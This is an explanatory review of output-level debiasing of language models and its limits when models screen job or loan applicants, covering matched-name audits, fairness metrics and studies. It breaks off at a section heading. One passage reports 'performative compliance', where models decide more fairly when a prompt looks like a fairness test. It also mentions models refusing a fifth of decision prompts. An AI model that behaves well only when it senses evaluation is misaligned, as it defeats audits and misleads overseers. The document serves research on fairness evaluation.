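# Output-level debiasing of large language models and its limits when the models make decisions

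## How language models make decisions about people, and what it means to debias their outputs

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the models learn stereotypes along with grammar and facts. Output-level debiasing is any attempt to reduce that bias by instructing the model, rewarding it for certain outputs or restricting what it can output, without directly altering its internal computation while it runs. Most of these methods were developed for chatbots and text generators, whose only product is text. Employers and lenders can also use the same models to sort applicants, and a correction designed for text may or may not make those decisions fair.

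### From an application to a decision

People can use a language model to make decisions with little more than a prompt. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for 70 kinds of decision, from visas to mortgages. One describes a 30-year-old accountant with glowing references and little experience, then asks whether the firm should make her an offer. Another line asks the model to answer yes or no. The researchers then recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" as the next token.

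Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used a stricter version for mortgages. They blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and outputs the one with the larger logit. The margin, which is A's logit minus B's, serves as a measure of confidence. With only two tokens left, a margin of $M$ corresponds to an approval probability of $1/(1+e^{-M})$, so a margin of 0 is 50 percent and a margin of 1 is about 73 percent. Whether a change in the margin reverses the decision depends on how close the case was. If changing the applicant's name lowers the margin by 1, a strong applicant who goes from 3 to 2 still gets the loan, with the approval probability falling from 95 to 88 percent, but an applicant who goes from 0.5 to −0.5 is denied.

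Many systems also ask for a score. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) has models decide whether to advance a job candidate and rate the candidate's quality from 0 to 100. For loans, models decide whether to approve the application and choose an interest-rate tier. Scores matter because someone will rank by them. If an employer interviews only the top ten candidates, a one-point difference at the cut-off can decide who gets an interview. Software may act on the answer automatically, or a recruiter may read it as advice. Leaving the decision to a recruiter is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people tend to defer to automated recommendations. Tamkin and colleagues do not consider this human review sufficient protection by itself.

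### Four ways of correcting what a model writes

The easiest correction is a fairness instruction, a sentence that anyone writing the prompt can add to tell the model not to let race, gender or similar traits affect its answer. Tamkin and colleagues tried a range of wordings. In some, they told the model that avoiding discrimination was really important, with up to four "really"s. In others, they said that discrimination was illegal. In one, they said that the applicant's personal details appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if someone had redacted them. With all of these instructions, the personal details stay in the prompt and the model still processes them.

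A second method is to ask the model to review its own answer. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tested this on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. One question describes a tutor with an African American student and a Caucasian student, one aiming for an A and the other just wanting to pass, and asks which student hopes for the A. The text gives no way to tell, so the right choice is "can't be determined". After the model answered, the researchers sent a follow-up: "Remove bias from your answer by answering the question again with a single letter." Across 15,556 questions, the bias score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.136 to 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype and 1 means the stereotyped answer every time. The second attempt corrected 19.5 percent of answers and turned 4.5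 percent from right to wrong.

That is a clear success on one model and one multiple-choice test, but it has not carried over everywhere. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to correct themselves, and their averages over eight benchmarks (six on fairness and two on general ability) fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 90.6 to 63.7 on BBQ but improved from 93.9 to 97.0 on another stereotype test. Training a model on examples of corrected answers worked much better, with averages above 80 compared with 77.5 for the best untreated model. The benefit of self-review may therefore depend heavily on whether a model has been trained to do it.

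Filters and rewriting tools work from outside the model. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduces a family of detectors that screen both prompts and responses for several risks, including social bias. A typical filter scores each message and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. In the conversations that *DyMT-ESB* (2026) examines, the threshold was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one blocked turn ended the exchange, but some biased replies still got through. Rewriting tools change the text instead of blocking it. The toolkit in *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) marks biased phrases, labels the type and severity of the bias, explains the problem and suggests neutral replacements, then rewrites the full passage. On a sample of news text, its two versions removed 58 and 61 percent of the bias, as scored by an AI judge.

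Rewriting is attractive because it needs only the finished text, while most other methods require access to training data, model internals or intermediate reasoning, as *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) points out. However, it often makes the system slower, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Decisions pose a more basic problem, because a denial that consists of the letter "B" contains no phrase for a rewriting tool to mark.

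Post-training goes deepest. After the initial learning from text, developers train the model further by rewarding preferred answers. In one common technique, direct preference optimization, the training data are prompts with two completions each, one preferred and one rejected. *BiasDPO* (2024) applies it to pairs in which the preferred completion is the less biased one. Let $r_w$ be the probability of the preferred completion under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original, and let $r_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected completion. For each prompt, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, small:

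$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the original model affect the loss. At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred completion and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when $\beta = 1$.

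Post-training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is still an output-level method because developers grade only the text, and any internal change that produces better-graded text satisfies the formula equally well.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports that preference training on 8,000 dialogues lowered Qwen2.5-7B's bias score on ambiguous questions from 10.02 to 6.25. When the model was also given stereotyped documents, training lowered the score from 24.01 to 21.68. The trained model with stereotyped documents therefore did considerably worse than the untrained model without them.

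Given results like these, the word "debiased" should be used carefully. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for anything treated with a mitigation technique, whether or not the technique worked.

### Two meanings of "output" and two kinds of harm

Nearly all the successes above come from bias tests that grade what a model writes or answers about groups. When a model screens applications, its output is a decision about one person. The literature uses "output" for both text and decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann use "fair outputs" to mean equal approval decisions, whereas the less biased output promised for a rewriting tool is prose.

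Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, similarly distinguish a model's "words" from its "actions". To test words, they described someone who had evacuated before a flood and asked models which gender or race that person most likely had. To test actions, they had the models play characters of different genders and races and choose whether to evacuate. The distinction is useful, but the experiment is indirect evidence about hiring or lending because the models were playing people, not judging applicants.

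The two outputs tend to cause different kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly. The survey by Gallegos and colleagues divides allocational harm into direct discrimination, based on the trait itself, and indirect discrimination, based on a proxy such as a college or postcode from which someone could infer the trait.

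*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 cited unfair allocation as a motive, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Some papers justified work on stereotypes by pointing to effects on résumé screening that they never measured. The review predates today's chatbots, so its counts describe older research. They matter less than the finding that researchers assumed biased portrayal leads to unfair allocation and seldom tested that assumption. The paper also argues that biased portrayal is harmful in its own right, and on that view a method that only corrects how a model's text portrays people still reduces harm.

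### Matched-application audits

Measuring harm by allocation requires a different method, which social scientists developed decades before language models. Comparing the real careers of Black and white workers cannot show whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. From the 1960s and 1970s on, researchers in Britain and elsewhere instead sent employers written applications from invented candidates. Others sent trained actors to interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and they know the study's purpose.

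In the best-known study using written applications, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They picked names that Massachusetts birth records showed to be distinctively white or distinctively African-American, and checked that people in public places in Chicago associated the names with the intended race. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly chose one résumé of each strength to carry an African-American name.

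Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. The estimated advantage of a white name equalled about eight extra years of experience. Stronger credentials did not close this gap. They raised callbacks from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for African-American names.

The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It measured callbacks, not whether applicants were hired. Some employers may not have inferred race from the names. A name can also suggest social class, although there was little relationship in the data between the callbacks a name received and the typical education of mothers who chose it.

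Matched-application audits are cleaner with language models than with employers, because a model that handles each request separately can't notice, as an employer would, that it has received the same résumé under two names. Researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to race, gender or another trait, and compare the decisions. The cue is usually a name, though it can be an explicit statement of race or, as in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), the applicant's neighbourhood. The concern about class remains. Morla and colleagues found that the impression of social class their names gave moved with the impression of race, so a name-based audit measures the response to everything the name suggests.

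### Decision gap, flip rate and impact ratio

In a hypothetical audit of 100 loan applications, the auditor submits each one twice, once with a white-associated name and once with a Black-associated name. The results for the 100 pairs follow.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions approved | 40 |
| Only the white-named version approved | 12 |
| Only the Black-named version approved | 4 |
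| Both versions denied | 44 |

White-named applications succeed 52 times in 100 and Black-named ones 44 times. The decision gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, which is 52 − 44 = 8 percentage points. With more than two groups, Li and colleagues subtract the lowest rate from the highest. The flip rate is the share of matched applications whose decision changes when only the identity cue changes, which is 12 + 4 = 16 in 100. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, which gives 44/52, or 0.85. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this lender would pass if the rule covered loans.

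The measures can give very different results. If eight of the 16 flips had gone each way, the gap would be zero and the impact ratio 1, but 16 applicants would still have received a different answer because of a name. If instead the 40 pairs with two approvals had been denied both times, the approval rates would be 12 and 4 percent. The gap and flip rate would keep their original values, but the impact ratio would fall to 0.33. The ratio is most sensitive where favourable decisions are rare, as they are in hiring. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, a gap of only 3.2 points corresponds to a ratio of 0.67. A flip rate can't be calculated for that study because no employer saw the same résumé under two names.

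Flips can also occur without bias, because many models give varying answers to the same prompt. If a model approves an application nine times in ten whatever the name, two submissions will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, which is more than the invented audit found. The imbalance in that audit, 12 flips one way and 4 the other, does point to bias, but it is weak evidence, since chance alone would split 16 flips at least that unevenly about 8 times in 100. A sound audit therefore needs more pairs, and it needs repeat runs of identical applications to show how much the model varies on its own. Random variation is even easier to mistake for bias when an audit compares several groups. Morla and colleagues proved that, with normally distributed noise, the spread among six groups averages 2.25 times the difference between two runs even when no group is at a disadvantage.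 In an earlier draft of their paper, they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

### Activations

An audit of this kind records what goes into a model and what comes out. In between, the model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the list using the tokens that came before. These lists are called activations. Gemma-3-12B, the Google model at the centre of Tripathy and Buckmann's study, has 48 layers. The activations at the last token of the prompt matter most for a decision, because information about name, income and credit score has collected there by the time the model computes "approve" or "deny" from that position. Subtracting the activations for one version of a matched application from those for the other shows how differently the model represents the two, even when both get the same answer.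 Researchers can add this difference back in to see whether the answer changes (steering), or alter activations during use so that information about a trait has less influence on the decision (internal editing). Output-level methods do not edit activations directly and may change them very little. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out to explain why self-review improves answers on tests of toxicity and social bias, when earlier work had found that it barely alters the activations.

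## The theoretical argument that fair text does not guarantee fair decisions

Critics of output-level debiasing make two claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the other. The weaker claim is that fair text does not ensure fair decisions. It rests on three premises:

1. Developers correct and test models mainly on what the models write or answer about groups.
2. A decision about one applicant is a different task, and a further rule often turns the model's answer into an outcome.
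3. A model can succeed at the first task and fail at the second.

The third premise carries the argument, and a single route to failure is enough to support it.

The stronger claim is that a model whose decisions pass a fairness test may still decide unfairly in other conditions. An auditor must choose a prompt, a way of conveying the applicant's identity, a mix of applicants and a cut-off. If the model's fairness depends on any of these choices, it can disappear when an employer changes them. This claim is more worrying in practice because it applies even to developers who audit decisions directly instead of testing text.

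### Text tests and decision tasks

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a model could show no disparity on text tests such as BBQ without meeting any of the definitions of fairness that researchers have developed for lending or hiring. The simplest of those definitions requires equal approval rates for every group. Few people accept even that as a full account of fairness, and a stereotype test does not measure approval rates.

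Morla and colleagues propose that parity between groups in a model's token-level output does not imply parity in its actions, a gap they call "masking". They suggest that a model could give "yes" nearly the same probability for two groups and still decide differently once software has sampled and parsed the answer. They describe this as a hypothesis. It comes from their own framework, and their benchmark did not support it in the way they predicted.

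A small difference in a model's probabilities can produce a systematic disparity in decisions, depending on how the software picks the answer. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 50.1 percent for one group and 49.9 percent for another. If the software draws answers at random in those proportions, approval rates differ by a negligible 0.2 percentage points. If it always picks the more likely answer, it approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

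Equal decisions can also mask unequal scores. When a model approves nearly everybody, almost no decisions flip, however much the scores differ. A stricter cut-off reveals the difference.

### How a cut-off changes the size of a disparity

Suppose a model scores applicants from two groups. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but the mean is 60 in group A and 58 in group B. The share of a group that scores above a cut-off $c$ is

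$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. At a cut-off of 60, group A's value of $z$ is 0 and half the group passes. Group B's is 0.2, and 42.1 percent pass.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Decision gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
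| 50 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 points | 0.94 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 points | 0.84 |
| 72.8 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 3.1 points | 0.69 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 0.61 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row. An auditor who tracks the decision gap would correctly report that raising the cut-off from 60 to 72.8 more than halved the disparity, while one who tracks the impact ratio would correctly report that the same change took the system from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it. The underlying difference is small, since a random applicant from group A outscores a random applicant from group B only about 56 percent of the time.

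Real scores may not be normally distributed, and then even the averages can be misleading. If three applicants from one group score 90, 50 and 40 and three from another score 62, 60 and 58, both groups average 60. An employer who hires only the top scorer will choose someone from the first group, but one who hires the top three will choose two from the second.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether differences in average score between groups predict differences in selection rates, using ten open models. In the résumé task, each pool held one candidate from each of eight race and gender groups, and the highest-scoring candidates filled a fixed number of places. The correlation was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. In a second task, essay grading, it was 0.89. The results probably differed because the essay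 scores were fairly symmetrical, while the résumé scores were lopsided with extreme outliers.

A measure based on ranks did much better, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.94. It compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in another, then subtracts the share of comparisons the first group loses from the share it wins. This measure has an advantage because candidates were also selected by rank, but that is a good reason to use it. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that an audit should resemble the way an employer will use the scores. The models tested were small or are now old, so the correlations may not hold for current models.

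Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same ranking. In an example from *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), all nine altered versions of a candidate ranking kept enough of the original top ten to clear a 0.80 threshold. An auditor using a four-fifths-style check would have passed the system, but measures of ranking stability and quality triggered warnings. One warning concerned the original ranking, before any demographic change, so it reflected poor ranking rather than bias.

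### Rating one applicant and choosing between two

When a model answers yes/no questions, it can approve everyone who is good enough. Suppose it scores one applicant 71 and an otherwise identical applicant with a different name 70. Both pass a cut-off of 60, so an audit of the yes/no answers finds no difference. But if an employer has a single vacancy and asks the model to choose between them, it will pick the applicant who scored 71 every time.

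Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, based a test on psychological research in which people's implicit biases predicted choices between two candidates better than separate judgments of each. GPT-4 treated groups almost equally on the 70 yes/no decisions from Tamkin and colleagues. But when it had to match a white and a Black candidate to an executive and a secretarial job, it more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job.

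GPT-4 wrote both candidates' profiles first, and differences between the profiles could have influenced the match, so this was not a matched-application audit. The model also had to pick someone even if it favored neither candidate, so only a lean over many choices counts as evidence of bias.

### Proxies and suppressed associations

An instruction to disregard gender works best if gender enters the decision through a recognisable mention, but it often enters through other details. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which language models readily guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. They also recall the Apple Card controversy, in which married couples noticed that wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. A lender can truthfully say this about its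 inputs and still produce unequal outcomes if other details stand in for gender.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained a language model to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The pronouns were deleted, but proxies for gender such as the word "mother" remained. The model recognised surgeons whose deleted pronouns were "he" and "him" 1.3 times as often as those whose pronouns were "she" and "her". A text test that names groups openly does not measure how a model uses such proxies. Some proxies are also relevant to the job, so finding one does not by itself prove that a decision was unfair.

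Developers grade only the text, so training may also suppress an association without removing it. A model might lose its association between a group and crime, or it might learn to recognise questions about discrimination and answer those carefully. Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that the effects of such training are superficial, but they caution against treating models as people with hidden beliefs. Whether the associations survive is an empirical question, which Tripathy and Buckmann, among others, have investigated by examining models' activations.

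### Fair decisions that change with the conditions

If a model has only learned to be careful when a question looks like a fairness test, its decisions should get worse as the question looks less like one. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this with 100 everyday moral dilemmas and 14 models. In one condition, labels such as "man, Asian" identified four people. In another, the model had to work out the same identities from logic-puzzle clues such as "A and B have the same gender". The model then chose between two courses of action, assuming that one of the four was the person in the dilemma.

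The researchers measured harm by counting how often adding a person's identity turned the model's decision against them, in dilemmas where it had favoured them without that information. This happened 4.4 percentage points more often with puzzles than with labels, averaged over the 13 models that answered often enough to analyse. Changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Misread puzzles do not explain the result, since nearly all the models identified people correctly more than 93 percent of the time even on hard puzzles, and the shift persisted among correctly solved puzzles.

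Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance", meaning fairness that depends on cues that an evaluation is under way. The experiment shows that the conditions matter but is less conclusive about the cause. Average treatment worsened for every race and gender they tested, including white people and men, so solving a puzzle may simply make models harsher. The researchers reply that a general disturbance would have moved favourable and unfavourable changes together, which is plausible but not certain. Their condition without identities contained no puzzle, so it can't resolve the question. The size and direction of the shift also varied between models. Smaller open models shifted most and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only modestly, while GPT-4o and two others became more favourable.

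Ordinary rewording can have a similar effect. *DeFrame* (2026) defines "framing disparity" as a model's bias level on positively framed prompts minus its level on negatively framed ones. The same stereotype produced markedly different bias levels in different wordings, so testing only one framing may give an unrepresentative result.

A fair decision can also become unfair when someone makes it part of a larger process. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this with a definition of fairness for individuals. Let $p_u$ and $p_v$ be the probabilities that two people are accepted, and let $D(u,v)$ measure how different the two are in ways that matter for the decision. Fairness requires

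$$|p_u-p_v| \le D(u,v)$$

so that similar people have similar chances. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.02 on this measure and a model would accept them with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50. The condition holds. But an employer with one place who always takes the higher number has turned those probabilities into 1 and 0, and the condition fails badly. Dwork and Ilvento also show that a procedure built to be fair for one mix of applicants may be significantly unfair for another.

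Group disparities can accumulate in the same way. If two successive screenings each have an impact ratio of 0.85 among the people they screen, both pass the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is about 0.72, which fails it.

Linking models in a chain may add bias. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) reports that models with little detectable bias on the questions from Tamkin and colleagues produced more biased results when linked, and that the bias grew over successive rounds. Morla and colleagues expected more elaborate prompts to have a similar effect but did not find one, although each of their decisions came from a single call rather than a real chain.

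### Earlier evidence from word embeddings and fine-tuned models

Researchers met a related problem before today's chatbots existed. Many of them measured bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and that other programs use as input. The usual measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each word $w$, it compares average similarity to two sets of words, such as career words $A$ and family words $B$:

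$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. The test adds up $s$ for male words and subtracts the total for female words. A positive result means the male words lie closer to the career words.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested researchers' assumption that lowering WEAT scores would make applications fairer. They decreased and increased the bias of embeddings and used them to build hundreds of models. Some models worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. In most settings, WEAT did not correlate with bias in the application, and in some the correlation was negative. The clearest positive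 relationship appeared in the pronoun task with one of the two types of embedding, where both WEAT and the application test used common career words.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) compared internal and application measures again, this time building the internal measures from the words in the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation from earlier work vanished when the internal measure used a different dataset from the application, with $r^2 = 0.025$, so one measure accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in the other. One bias measure can therefore stand in for another mainly when the two cover the same material, and even then not always.

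Steed and colleagues tested whether stereotypes in RoBERTa, a language model, persist after fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific task. Before fine-tuning, they applied a debiasing algorithm, added random noise or replaced the learned weights altogether. These changes barely affected the gaps between men and women in occupation classification. The fine-tuning data explained far more. A 10 percent rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in women's rate of correct classification relative to men's. However, rebalancing those data did not close the gaps either.

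Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had more success. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned a model on tasks that penalised bias, then fine-tuned it again for a new task with no further correction, and reported that the reduction in bias carried over. Steed and colleagues consider this broadly compatible with their own results, since in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned before.

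In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that bias in the original model is unimportant. They noted that the earlier work mostly covered older, fine-tuned models and measured bias differently before and after adaptation. They adapted newer models by prompting alone and used the same measure throughout. Across 40 occupations, gender bias in the models' next-token predictions correlated at 0.94 or more with bias in their prompted answers.

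That correlation describes the pattern of bias across occupations, not the amount. For the largest Llama model in the study, average bias fell from 22 to 10 percent with a multiple-choice prompt, but the pattern persisted. Both measurements also used the same sentences about pronouns. None of this research compared a chatbot's text about groups with its decisions on applicants, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

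### Objections

A decision is also an output, so developers can correct it directly, either by rewarding a model for giving matched applications the same answer or by adjusting its scores before anyone acts on them. This is a good answer to the weaker claim, because the gap between text and decisions no longer matters if developers correct the decisions themselves.

*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) explains that Dwork and Ilvento found ways to combine fair classifiers that preserve fairness without changing the classifiers' internal workings. The simplest way to select $k$ people fairly from $n$ is a lottery, which gives everyone a $k/n$ chance but ignores merit. The paper's aim is to find the most useful selection that still meets the fairness condition. These guarantees require someone to specify which applicants count as similar, which is hard to do for a pile of résumés.

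Another objection is that the theoretical argument shows that output-level debiasing can fail, but not how often. Several results above are mild or even reassuring: average scores predicted selection well for essays, GPT-4 handled the yes/no decisions almost evenly, and the masking hypothesis did not hold up as predicted when the researchers who proposed it tested it. Few methods in machine learning come with guarantees, so the useful question is how often output-level debiasing fails and how badly.

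Anthis and colleagues argue that strict fairness is intractable for a general-purpose model because it serves too many populations and uses for any one standard to hold for all of them. This is a stronger claim than the argument requires. A bank that uses a model for one loan product has a much narrower problem, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluation in specific contexts.

People disagree about what a fair decision is, and some of their criteria conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions for a system that estimates probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Calibration means, for example, that 80 percent of the borrowers in each group who receive a score of 80 percent do repay. Balance for the positive class means that borrowers who repay have the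 same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for borrowers who default. They proved that a system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same overall rate of repayment. A system that comes close to meeting all three must also come close to one of those special cases.

A small example shows the conflict. A lender scores each applicant at either 80 or 20 percent and approves those with 80. There are two groups of 100 applicants, and the scores are calibrated in each.

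| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 32 |
| Scored 80%, and approved | 50 (40 would repay) | 20 (16 would repay) |
| Scored 20%, and denied | 50 (10 would repay) | 80 (16 would repay) |
| Average score of those who would repay | 68% | 50% |
| Share of those who would repay that the lender approves | 80% | 50% |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, so the lender is fair by that criterion. Yet a reliable borrower in group B is much less likely to get a loan than one in group A, and the overall approval rates, 20 percent for group B and 50 percent for group A, give an impact ratio of 0.4. Whether the lender is biased therefore depends on the criterion. A matched-application audit uses a different one, that changing only the applicant's name should not change the decision, and this lender could pass it.

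## Experiments comparing what models say about groups with what they choose

Several research teams have given the same model both a text test and a choice task, and have repeatedly found models that pass the first but choose unfairly in the second. These results support the argument that fair text does not guarantee fair decisions. However, few of the choices studied were decisions about applicants, and the two tasks often differed in more than their subject. For example, a text test like BBQ lets a model answer "can't be determined", while most choice tasks make it pick a side.

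### Dialect as a cue to race

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earlier experiments. It adapts the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play recordings of different dialects or languages and ask listeners what the speaker is like. In the adapted version, a language model reads a tweet in African American English, or one with the same meaning in Standard American English, and supplies a trait to describe the author.

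According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt named race, and negative ones when only dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then recent models trained on human feedback. One would expect this if post-training had mainly taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. But dialect also conveys class, region and formality, so the two versions of a tweet differ in more than the race they suggest.

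*Dialect vs Demographics* cites research finding that reward models, which grade answers during post-training, were on average 4 percent less accurate on text in African American Language and often preferred more mainstream English. Post-training that makes a model's statements about Black people more positive could therefore also make the model less favourable to the way some of them write.

Two later papers extend the method. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweet writers on a scale, one at a time or in pairs, and showed stronger bias when rating them in pairs. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tests something closer to allocation, using three housing scenarios and 260 sentences, each in two American and two Nigerian varieties of English. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, so they reflect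 a model's idea of those varieties, although two native speakers checked them.

### Word associations and role assignments

The best-known comparison of what models say with what they choose is the study by Bai and colleagues, whose job-matching task was discussed in the theoretical argument. Its journal version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), begins with existing tests. GPT-4 correctly declined to guess on 98 percent of BBQ's ambiguous questions, continued passages about different groups with similar sentiment for each, and overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

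The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two group labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. Suppose the stereotype links girls with humanities subjects $H$ and boys with sciences $S$, and let $N(\text{girl},H)$ be the number of humanities subjects the model labels "girl". The score is

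$$\frac{N(\text{girl},H)}{N(\text{girl},H)+N(\text{girl},S)}+\frac{N(\text{boy},S)}{N(\text{boy},H)+N(\text{boy},S)}-1$$

In one answer, GPT-4 labelled five humanities subjects and two sciences "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects "boy". This answer scores 0.43 (5/7 + 5/7 − 1) on a scale from −1, a perfect reversal of the stereotype, to 1, a perfect match. Random labelling averages about 0.

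Across the eight models, average scores showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black". This is weaker evidence of racial bias than it looks, because English has used "black" figuratively for bad things for centuries. The bias was smaller when African names replaced the colour words, and there was none with Asian and Hispanic names.

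The experiments tested choices with a decision matched to each stereotype. In one, the model writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running one workshop on weddings and another on management, then suggests who should lead each. A stereotyped assignment counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, so an unbiased model should average 0.5 over many runs. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for lower-status jobs, and did the same for applicants with Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names.

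Decisions showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, all except those about Buddhism and body weight. These results are again averages over the eight models. The two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family were the most biased, while Alpaca-7B and the smallest Llama 2 model were much less so. One of the 19 biases favoured a marginalised group, gay candidates. Decision bias was weaker overall than word association bias. The models refused to answer 20 percent of the decision prompts but none of the word association prompts. Bai and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training.

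Because the model has to give Julia and Ben a workshop each, even a very slight bias could produce the stereotyped pairing nearly every time. BBQ rewards the model for declining to choose, and GPT-4's 98 percent shows that it did so when it had that option, which the decision test does not offer. Both findings are useful, but the difference between them partly reflects the options each test allowed.

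Some of the decisions are also unlike anything an employer or lender does. To test negative associations with Black people, one prompt describes a Black and a white preschooler in a drawing competition and asks the model which child should draw the concept "painful" and which "joyful". The researchers chose subtle tasks like this because a model is less likely to identify them as tests of racism. The job recommendations are the closest to real allocation decisions.

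### How well associations predicted decisions

If word associations predicted decisions well, developers could use a simple word association test to check for biased decisions. Bai and colleagues examined this in GPT-4 with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a stereotyped decision change with the association score. The coefficient was 0.986, so each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds by $e^{0.986}$, or about 2.68. If the chance of a stereotyped decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be 60 percent at a score of 0.43 and 73 percent at a score of 1.

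That relationship is real but loose, and the method may exaggerate it. GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt so that the researchers could pair each decision with a score. Its own word pairings were therefore part of the text it was processing when it made the decision, and they could have influenced the result. The decision tasks also closely mirrored the word tests. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how realistic the decisions are, but they also take it as a sign that bias tests predict decisions better when the tests and decisions are similar. Research on word embeddings pointed to the same conclusion.

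The researchers also asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, and it largely failed to find any. This casts doubt on the self-review methods that developers use to correct text, because a model can only revise a stereotyped job recommendation if it recognises the stereotype.

### What changed when the model assessed one person

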